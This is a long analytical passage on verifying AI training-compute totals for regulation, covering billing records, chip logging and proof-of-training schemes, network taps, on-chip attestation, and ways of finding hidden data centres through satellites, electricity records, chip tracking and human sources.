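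Sensor readings are less reliable when the developer operates the machines, because the developer also controls the software that collects them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that an operator could forge or replay the readings. They instead clamped their own probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. A regulator could trust such a probe more, but would need physical access to the chips to install and protect it.

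Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape oversight by calling its computing "internal". Regulators could apply this by requiring the data-centre division to treat each research team as a customer and log which chips it used and for how long. The developer would still write the log, but a regulator could check the total against sales records, electricity bills and audited accounts. Omitting a large run would leave a gap between the log and those records, so the developer would have to disguise the run as other work to hide it.

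### Privacy and competition

Critics worry that governments would make cloud companies inform on their customers. The 2024 proposal was open to this objection because it covered every foreign customer, however small. Heim and colleagues reply that a threshold scheme would affect only a few large companies, and that data protection law mainly protects individuals. Providers could also keep the records themselves and report a customer only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

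This answer works well for bills but less well for sensor data. Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as preserving privacy because it never reads the code or the training data. But Weiss and colleagues used similar readings to identify which neural network was running, and a competitor might pay for that information. If providers use workload classification, they should send the regulator only the result and delete the detailed readings once the result can no longer be disputed.

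Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI models as well as computing capacity, so they would be monitoring competitors. They already have the billing records, but a legal duty to analyse those records would give their staff a reason to study a rival's training. The law could forbid them to use the results for anything other than enforcing the threshold and require a separate team to do the work.

Compliance costs could also drive small cloud companies out of the market and increase the largest providers' share of it. Exempting providers with fewer than 150 H100s would avoid much of this problem, because they could not supply 10^25 FLOP in a year, even for 8-bit training at full speed. For providers above that size, counting chip-hours would add little to the cost of billing, but the smaller ones might struggle to pay for workload classification or investigations into who owns their customers.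 Regulators could therefore require billing alerts from every provider above the minimum size and ask for the more expensive checks only when a customer triggers an alert.

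## Technical checks on a declared training run

Invoices and electricity bills put an upper limit on estimates of how much computing a developer did, but they cannot show that a particular run was the size the developer declared. An outsider has to examine the run itself to confirm its size, and developers are reluctant to hand over the model and its training data. Researchers have suggested testing the records a developer keeps during training, recording the data that enters and leaves the data centre, and having the chips count their own operations.

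### Shavit's scheme

Much of this work builds on a scheme that Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It has three steps:

1. The chips keep a log. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of the weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) pauses the work and copies that piece. The developer stores the copy. The chip calculates a hash of it and either stores the hash or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
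2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run. This contains the settings, the training data in the order the model processed it, and a series of checkpoints.
3. The verifier picks chips at random, collects their hashes and asks the developer for the transcript that explains each one. It then tests whether the training in the transcript would have produced those weights.

A single piece of the weights is strong evidence because two different runs would not produce the same piece by chance. Even if every number in it were rounded to one bit, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible versions.

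To protect the developer's secrets, Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. Later it loads the full transcript onto the trusted cluster, which compares it with the hashes and runs the tests. The verifier learns whether the transcript passed but never sees the weights or the data.

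If the transcript passes, the cluster can use it to calculate the total training compute. For a dense model, the formula is 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, both of which are in the transcript. The cluster could report only whether the total is above 10^25 FLOP.

The scheme works only if the logging firmware runs unaltered on every chip in question and can find the weights in the chip's memory, which different training programs store in different places. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for the firmware to identify which work it should log. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only those that the developer lets the verifier monitor. Verifiers would need a separate way to find chips outside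 the scheme.

Shavit also left the central step unsolved, which is how to prove that a transcript describes the run that really took place.

### Re-running part of the training

The most direct test is to repeat the run and see whether it produces the same model, but this would take as much computing power as the original run. A government that did it for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined.

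Shavit therefore borrowed an idea from "proof of learning", which Hengrui Jia and colleagues developed in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, trains the earlier one on the data listed in the transcript and compares the result with the later one. If the developer used substantially more data between those checkpoints than it declared, the retrained model will differ from the later checkpoint.

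A successful re-run supports the declared number of parameters and tokens for that stretch of training. To trust the total, the verifier also needs to know that the run began from scratch, because any earlier training would be missing from the transcript. Shavit suggests that developers generate the starting weights with a public random-number program and a short seed, the number that determines the program's output. The verifier can then generate the same weights and compare them with the first checkpoint.

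### Why an exact match is hard

An honest re-run will rarely give exactly the same weights. Computers round results to a limited number of digits, so the order of the calculations can affect the answer. In FP16, a 16-bit number format, adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the computer first adds 1 to −65,504, the format cannot represent the result, −65,503, and rounds it back to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

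Different chips add numbers in different orders. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short calculation whose correct answer is 0.002. An Nvidia A100 returns 0.0020, while an Nvidia L40S returns 0. Even the same chip can give different results if its software schedules the work differently.

Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so small rounding differences build up. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that a few training steps are reproducible apart from these differences if the starting weights and the data are fixed. But two complete runs with different random starting weights end with different and equally valid models.

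The verifier therefore has to accept an approximate match. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the error like this:

error = (distance between the re-run and declared checkpoints) ÷ (average distance the weights moved in the two versions of the segment)

If the weights moved about 100 units in both the declared segment and the re-run, and the re-run ended 2 units from the declared checkpoint, the error would be 2%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a set tolerance. A stricter tolerance catches more false records but also leads to more false accusations against honest developers.

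*OVIG* (2026) warns that a single distance becomes less reliable as the segment gets longer. It proposes comparing gradients (the calculated adjustments to the weights) instead, while allowing for legitimate differences between chips. It also says exact replay is hard to use in training optimised for speed.

Badash and colleagues try to remove the differences altogether. They worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips order and round their calculations, then wrote a program that imitates them on an ordinary processor. In their tests, the program matched the chips' results bit for bit when multiplying matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in training, so a verifier who knows which chip a developer used could check individual calculations exactly. But one multiplication of that size takes only about 1.4 × 10^11 operations, and the tests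 did not cover a training run spread over thousands of chips.

Exact replay is easier for inference than for training. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a verifier can reproduce a model's output bit for bit on most Nvidia setups if the operator records the type of chip, the exact weights and how it grouped requests into batches. This could also help check training totals, because generating synthetic data and reinforcement learning attempts is inference. A verifier could regenerate a random sample and check how many tokens the model produced. However, the weights keep changing during reinforcement learning, so the developer would have to save many versions of them.

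### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues developed Shavit's idea into what they call proof of training data, which adds two cheaper tests to re-running.

One test relies on a model's short-term memory. Just after training on a passage, a model predicts it better than similar text it has never seen, but this advantage fades. The verifier samples a small part of the data from each segment of the run and measures how well the checkpoints before and after that segment predict the sample. If the model trained on the data, its predictions should improve at the checkpoint immediately after the segment.

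The other test requires the developer to fix the starting weights and the order of the data before training. Both are determined by a seed, which the developer calculates from the hashes of all its training data plus a random number of its own. Changing a single character in the data set would change the seed and produce a completely different order. This makes it very hard for the developer to find a different data set later that also fits its checkpoints.

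The researchers tried these tests on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, 18 in all. They also used published checkpoints from Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. When they sampled 1% of the data, the new tests used 1.3% as much compute as the original training. At that ratio, testing a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 92,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or about four days on 1,000 chips.

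The tests that need little compute detected when a transcript listed data that the model had not trained on, even if this was only 5% of a segment. But a developer that wants to stay below a compute threshold would declare too little data, which these tests are worse at detecting. When the researchers added 50% more data to one segment and left it out of the transcript, the memory test did not detect it, because a verifier cannot test for data it does not know about. Re-running the segment did reveal the extra data. The researchers accept that modest additions in a few segments could still escape their checks.

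Baker and colleagues also suggest using scaling laws to test the declared compute total. A verifier could check whether successive checkpoints improve at the expected rate. A model that performs much better than its declared compute would predict deserves a closer look. The method is too imprecise to help with a developer at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but it could expose a large understatement.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap. Proof of training data requires the developer to fix the data in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own data during training. For reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, the method may not fully verify a substantial part of the training compute.

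The tests also assume that the verifier can see the transcript, including the data and weights, and has chips that can reproduce the run closely enough. Choi and colleagues suggest that a trusted cluster could keep this material confidential, but they did not build one. They describe their methods as an opening proposal and do not claim to have proved them secure.

### How many records to check

A verifier does not have to check every record to have a good chance of finding a false one. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one is:

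1 − (1 − p)^k

If a fraction p of the records are false, a random check lands on a true record with probability 1 − p, and all k checks do so with probability (1 − p)^k. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks will find at least one false record with a probability of 96%. For large collections, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the number of records, and is about the same for ten million as for a billion.

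Determining whether a run crossed a threshold may take far fewer checks. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP but used 10^25, omitting a tenth of the work. If this made a tenth of the records false, 29 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

The amount of computing needed depends on what a record is. If each record is a model's answer to a user, 3,200 checks take little computing. If the records are segments of a training run, each check takes far more. A run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP might be divided into 1,000 equal segments, so there would be no reason to make 3,200 checks. Re-running 29 segments would take about 180,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or 1,000 chips for roughly eight days. A government could do this for a disputed case, but probably not for every model.

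The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If checks detected false records only half the time, the probability of finding 0.1% misreporting with 3,200 checks would fall from 96% to 80%. The verifier can sample only the records it knows about, so sampling gives no information about records the developer never disclosed.

Shavit uses the same reasoning to calculate how many chips a verifier should sample. At full speed, a run of about 10^25 FLOP would occupy 314 H100s for a year. If each chip logs its weights about once every ten days, a verifier would have to examine 771 chips a year from a fleet of 100,000 to have a 90% chance of finding one from that run. A run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP involves more chips, so examining 60 a year would be enough.

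For a fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents, like OpenAI's in 2025, the same calculation gives about 13,000 chips to examine a year for the smaller run and 1,000 for the larger one. These figures apply only to runs at least twice the threshold, because a log entry from before a run crosses the threshold does not show a violation. To find runs only slightly above the threshold, the verifier would need to examine about twice as many chips.

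### Recording what enters and leaves the data centre

Another approach is to record the data centre's communications without changing the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. A tap would typically sit just inside the point where the data centre removes internet encryption, before the traffic reaches the chips.

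The device hashes the content of all this traffic, such as users' questions and the model's answers. It sends only the hashes to the verifier, and both sides can note when they arrive. The developer keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The developer sends that data to a secure facility, which checks that it matches the hashes and that the declared model gives those answers to those questions. The developer cannot leave a record out of the pool being sampled, because the verifier already has its hash.

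Each data packet also carries technical labels, such as connection numbers, whose values the operator can often choose freely. The device overwrites these labels and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither the labels nor the timing can carry information that the hashes would miss.

In most designs of this kind, both sides have to trust the same processor. This is a problem because, as Cankaya and colleagues note, no single technique can assure a rival state that a chip contains no hidden functions. Their design avoids the need for such a processor in two ways:

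- The verifier relies on the processor that calculates the hashes, while the developer controls the one that times their release. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without any computing, give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The developer can confirm that only hashes leave, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has changed them.
- The device needs random numbers to replace some of the labels. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.

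The taps do not measure operations, so they cannot confirm a training total on their own. They are more useful for checking a developer's account of what its chips did the rest of the time. Suppose a developer says 17 million H100-hours went into serving users. Cankaya and colleagues use a rate of 2,000 tokens per chip per second for a fully busy cluster. At that rate, the chips would have sent out about 1.2 × 10^14 tokens, and the hashed records should show roughly that much traffic. If the records showed only a hundredth of that, the developer would have to explain what else the chips were doing.

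The design is meant for clusters that serve users, and its taps do not capture traffic inside the data centre, including synthetic data that a model generates and uses there. The taps make it difficult to take the results of undeclared work out of the data centre, but they do not prevent the work. By the researchers' worst-case estimate, a terabyte of data could still leave a cluster of 200,000 chips undetected in under three days, unless verifiers learn to reproduce model outputs exactly. The design also assumes that data cannot leave the building any other way, which somebody would have to check.

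Taps inside the data centre would reveal more. But Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap between servers could fill a one-terabyte drive about every ten seconds, and one between individual chips about ten times as fast, so the taps could store only a random sample. Researchers have not yet solved the problem of using this sample to establish which program a cluster ran and that it ran nothing else.

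### Counting operations on the chip

A simpler method would be for each chip to count its own operations and report the total. Current chips can do part of this. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 has performance counters for floating-point operations, memory use, power and traffic between chips. An operator could read each chip's counters before and after a run and add up the differences across all the chips.

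The sum would differ slightly from the legal total because counters include the repeated work that the EU excludes. Counters also don't show which model an operation was for. Engineers designed them to find faults, so they are accessible to the chip's firmware and have little protection against an operator who wants to change the readings. Ansari considers them the cheapest option and the weakest against a dishonest operator. They would suit a national regulator dealing with cooperative cloud providers.

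#### Signed readings

Attestation makes a reading harder to fake. In the process O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip creates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to the verifier before any measurement begins. A meter records the chip's activity, preferably in a protected area that the operator cannot reach. The chip signs the reading with its private key, and the verifier uses the public key to confirm that the signature is genuine.

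A valid signature shows that the reading came from a particular chip and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the meter was accurate or that the developer submitted readings from every chip. To help detect missing readings, Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could keep a secure count of the certificates they issue, so that the verifier would notice if one were missing.

The H100 already has some of what this requires. Nvidia builds a secret key into each chip at the factory, and the chip can check that its firmware is genuine and produce signed reports about its own state. But Nvidia designed these features for cloud customers who want to protect their data from others on the same machines. The features do not protect a chip against its owner, who can open it in a laboratory. A large training run uses thousands of chips, and Ansari reported in April 2026 that Nvidia's protected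 mode did not yet work across several at once, although Nvidia planned to add this.

Such features have a mixed security record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technology of this type. Manufacturers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

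#### The guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second, independent "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. All data and instructions going into or out of the chip would pass through this processor, so it could read them. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign anything.

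The guarantee processors in a cluster would exchange signed records, add up the operations for each model and check that no operation is counted twice. They could then certify that a developer had trained a model with less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number. Of all the proposals, this one fits a compute threshold best, because a developer that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP could prove to the AI Office that it was below the threshold and keep everything else secret.

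It also requires the most new hardware. The verifier has to trust the enclosure, the processor's design and every company that helped make it. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be public so that anyone can examine it. They are confident that some version is feasible, but say early versions may have to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. According to Ansari, nobody has yet published how much the extra processor would slow down the AI chip.

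A different design would spread thousands of small security circuits across the AI chip, each tracking how much more computing the chip's owner may do. Ansari reports that 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. The system would have many backups, but no enclosure would physically protect the circuits.

### How close these methods are to use

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related methods for checking or controlling AI compute on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D (research and development), and speculative. "Requires R&D" means a method is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The network-tap design came out after the ratings.

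| Method | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | Tests or use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of learning, Shavit's scheme | Requires R&D | Choi and colleagues' related tests on models with up to 1 billion parameters, using four Nvidia A40s |
| Network taps at the edge of the data centre | Not rated | Software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues at 39 megabits per second |
| Attestation with existing chips | Near-term | In commercial use for cloud security |
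| Attestation secure against a hostile state | Requires R&D | None reported |
| On-chip counting designed for regulators | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
| Guarantee processor | Requires R&D | None reported |

Ansari rates cloud billing records and physical inspection as deployable now, but most methods that could show what the chips did are still being researched.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the companies started in January 2027, the first chips would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030 and widespread between 2032 and 2034. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that logging weights on chips, as in Shavit's scheme, is one to five years away.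 These estimates assume that somebody pays for the work and that chip companies agree to do it.

None of these studies reports a test on a large commercial cluster. The GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues checked took about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP, and the EU threshold is roughly 1.5 million times higher. The simulation by Cankaya and colleagues was about 2,500 times slower than one typical connection at the edge of a data centre, although they point to existing equipment that handles such speeds. In their July 2025 summary, Baker and colleagues say many of the technologies they discuss have yet to be built or properly tested.

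Large training runs are messier than experiments. Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A transcript of such a run would have to record each restart and any change in how the chips divided the work. Nobody has shown how often an honest developer would fail a re-run under those conditions. Until somebody does, a regulator could not safely fine a developer for a segment that didn't match.

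A regulator could still use parts of this work without waiting for new chips. It could require developers to fix their random seeds, record the order of their data, and submit hashes of their checkpoints during training. In a dispute, it could choose a few segments for the developer to re-run. Choi and colleagues suggest a similar check, in which the developer repeats a segment on its own cluster and saves checkpoints often enough that the verifier can check the stretches between them on its own machines. These checks would not cover reinforcement learning well, and the regulator would still need a secure place to compare the results. But they would test the declared number of tokens, which neither a cloud bill nor the finished weights can confirm.

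## Finding computing capacity that nobody declared

All of these checks start from a run that the developer has disclosed. Suppose a developer declares a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP but not another of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A verifier could re-run every segment of the declared run and confirm its total exactly without learning anything about the undeclared one.

Baker and colleagues distinguish between undeclared training runs in data centres that the verifier knows about and those in hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips. Invoices, job logs and electricity meters help the regulator check known data centres, but when the computing capacity is hidden, the regulator has nobody to ask for these records.

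### Who could hide a data centre

A listed company would find it hard to hide a data centre. At $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $300 million, and the company would have to keep that sum, the building and the electricity bills out of accounts that outside auditors check. Its chip supplier, lenders and builders would also have their own records. It could understate its compute far more easily by mislabelling work in a known data centre. The AI Office and California's Attorney General would therefore gain little by searching for secret ones.

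A hostile state faces fewer obstacles to hiding computing capacity. It can pay from a secret budget, order its builders and electricity company to say nothing, and use the model without selling it. Under an agreement between rival states, each side would want evidence about sites the other had not declared, even if it could check the declared ones thoroughly. Privately held companies fall between listed companies and states. They publish less than listed companies but usually still depend on suppliers, banks and staff who may talk.

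### Three sub-problems

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, asks how small a site can be before rules about it become unenforceable. Their starting point is that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under a "control regime", meaning that somebody monitors what the chips do. They divide the work into three sub-problems:

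- **Preventing escape from the control regime:** chips at monitored sites must not carry out a forbidden run.
- **Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition:** newly made chips must go to monitored sites.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** inspectors must find the chips that already exist elsewhere.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that only the detection of hidden capacity stops working as the threshold falls. Inspectors monitor known chips one by one, so a lower threshold makes their job larger and more expensive, but still possible. New chips can still be tracked because they come from very few factories. Hidden sites get harder to recognise as they get smaller, and they resemble a larger number of ordinary buildings.

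The proposed regime for monitored sites is rather optimistic. It starts by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, and it relies partly on chip-level tools that nobody has yet built to the necessary standard. If those fail, the authorities can cut the power. A treaty might allow that, but the AI Office could hardly switch off a data centre over a disagreement with a developer about reinforcement learning.

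Their point about hidden capacity does not depend on that optimism. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found much more detail on monitoring known sites than on finding unknown ones. Two of the eight include no method for finding hidden capacity.

### What satellites can see

Satellite images can show the equipment that cools chips, though not the chips themselves. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat and needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The computing equipment fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, and so much cooling is unusual on a building that small. According to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 43% of American commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

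Sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents generally use air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units.

The main test of this comes from Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). They conclude that satellites can find most sites of 10 MW or more if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much worse below that size.

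This is weak evidence for a precise limit. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might have detected a 6 MW site if the sample had included one. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure rests on this single analysis. The analysis shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

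The figure may also be too optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data centre. If it did so once in 1,000 times, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads. Epoch AI's experience also suggests that searching a whole country is harder than classifying a sample. Epoch looks for data centres using news reports, satellite images and its own earlier research, then studies permits and company documents. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that it may miss obscure sites and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. A 100 MW site is ten times the size at which Clymer's program began to fail, and most American owners are not hiding anything. When Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch's catalogue, which concentrates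 on large sites, it covered 15% of the world's AI computing capacity.

Once somebody has found a site, outsiders can estimate its size fairly well. For Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry, analysts combined satellite images, a model of how much power the cooling equipment can support, regulatory filings and data on chips. They estimated 237 MW of power for computing equipment and 199,000 H100-equivalents.

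Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can bar them from its airspace. Ground sensors can pick up vibration and noise from cooling equipment, even when it is underground, but they have to be close by, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

### From the size of a site to a threshold

A site's size determines how quickly it can reach a threshold. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, which gives these times:

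| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Very large plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those of a hospital | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
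| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |

Satellites are a useful safeguard at 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York. A site of 1,000 H100s, too small to stand out in satellite images, would need eight years to reach it, and by then its chips would be badly out of date. The same site would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in ten months, and a patient state could wait that long. A site of 5,000 H100s could reach the EU's threshold in two months. It would draw about 5 MW, a size that Clymer's sample did not cover. At 10^24, satellites would be close to useless, because even a container of 100 chips could finish within a year.

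This matters most for international agreements, because some proposals set very low limits. Koopmanschap and Barten examined one by Aaron Scher and colleagues that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor any site with more than 16 H100s. Two others would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence starting at 10^25. A site with 10,000 H100s would take eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the ban would be much easier to police than the licence requirement.

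The table will also become outdated, because satellites detect cooling and chips do more computing per watt each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that computing per watt grows 1.34 times a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that now holds 10,000 H100-equivalents would hold about 24,000 in three years, and could then reach 10^25 FLOP in 12 days and 10^26 in four months. Epoch's projection for Omaha implies faster growth, from about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt in September 2026 to 2,300 in the third quarter of 2028.

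Developers can also split a training run across several sites if the training method tolerates slow connections between them. A regulator would then have to find a group of sites that were each too small to attract attention. Koopmanschap and Barten expect improvements in such methods to make any given threshold harder to maintain. They also expect better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, which would force governments to lower the threshold to keep covering those capabilities.

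Even without these changes, deliberate concealment would weaken satellite detection. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They say the uncertainty is large and the subject needs more research.

### Electricity records

An electricity company can look for undeclared data centres among customers whose demand is high and nearly constant. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre uses about the same amount at any hour.

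Many other electricity customers also have steady demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably too low because it misses many sites in China. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants can look similar on a meter. At 1 MW, the candidates include hospitals, hotels and cold stores, and at 0.1 MW there are millions of commercial customers in the United States alone.

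Training a large language model can also take little power. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. He found no published study that measured how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

Electricity records are most useful when combined with satellite images. A data centre might look like a warehouse from above but use as much power as a small factory, and an official who compared the records with the images would notice the mismatch. But the electricity company has to cooperate, and a hostile state could forbid it to. A state could also generate the power itself, away from the public grid.

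### Counting who owns the chips

Regulators can use chip sales to estimate how much computing capacity could be hidden, without searching for buildings. They can add up all the AI chips ever sold and subtract those with known owners. The remainder is the most that unknown owners can have.

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's figures to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. The figures attributed 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to others, including smaller known companies. They expect researchers could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

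These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) puts one million H100-equivalents at about 5% of the world total, which implies a total of around 20 million. The number of physical chips may be quite different.

Even as a rough limit, a million is not very reassuring, since that many H100-equivalents could reach 10^25 FLOP in seven hours. There are also three reasons to doubt the figure:

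- Epoch works from company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports, not from a register of chips. In April 2026 it found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the "other" category by about a million H100-equivalents. One bookkeeping error was thus as large as the whole estimate of what might be hidden.
- Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not where they are or who uses them. The limit assumes that every chip with a known owner is at a site the regulator knows about, but an owner could keep some of its chips elsewhere.
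- The total is growing quickly. Epoch's breakdown by owner stops at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. At that pace, the total would pass 50 million by the end of 2026, and if the unexplained share stayed the same, the unexplained amount would also be 2.6 times as large.

In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch. Large listed companies like these are the least likely to be hiding data centres.

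China's capacity is much harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates, one based on chip supply and the other on the computing needs of Chinese AI models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. The agreement is encouraging, but the article treats the figure as reliable only to within a factor of ten, mainly because of smuggling and how little outsiders know about remote access to foreign chips. An estimate this uncertain could not reveal a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or even one of a million.

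### Tracking chips from the factory

A government could get a better count by starting with chip production. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips because it would be too large and complex.

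Under one proposed system, officials would track each new chip from manufacture through testing and packaging to installation at a monitored site. They would by default refuse transfers to unmonitored sites, and they would stop production at factories they could not track.

Finding undeclared computing capacity would require a record of each chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not cover every chipmaker, and most of its estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents is 0.05% of a world total of 20 million, so no estimate based on sales revenue would reveal that it was undeclared. A register of serial numbers could reveal this if somebody periodically checked that the chips were still where the register listed them.

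Without such checks, large numbers of chips can be smuggled undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, enough for 66 clusters of 10,000. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

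Investigators can use public records to partly trace how chips reached their users. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries' trade figures often differ for ordinary reasons. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to identify routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reached Chinese users, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutions. Such work can show that a route exists, but usually months after the chips have arrived.

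Factory tracking would also miss every chip sold before it began. If capacity kept growing 2.6 times a year, those older chips would make up 38% of the world total after one year and 15% after two. But a compute threshold is a fixed amount, so a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could still cross it in 29 days, however many new chips others had bought. The risk would last until the old chips wore out, which usually takes several years. If tracking worked, no new chips could reach secret sites, so officials would have to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began. That is a strong reason to start tracking early, even before anyone agrees on what the chips may do.

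### People who know

A large hidden data centre needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies' work as three of their six main layers of verification, and class satellite images and public information only as supplements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources as usable within a year, far sooner than most technical methods. People can also report things that no satellite or meter would show, such as the purpose of a training run.

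How well human sources work depends on how many people know about the undeclared site and how loyal they are. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 63% with 100 people and 10% with 10 people. Human sources are therefore also less reliable for smaller sites, which employ fewer people. In a hostile state, the chance per person may be far lower, and people's decisions are not independent when they fear the same police.

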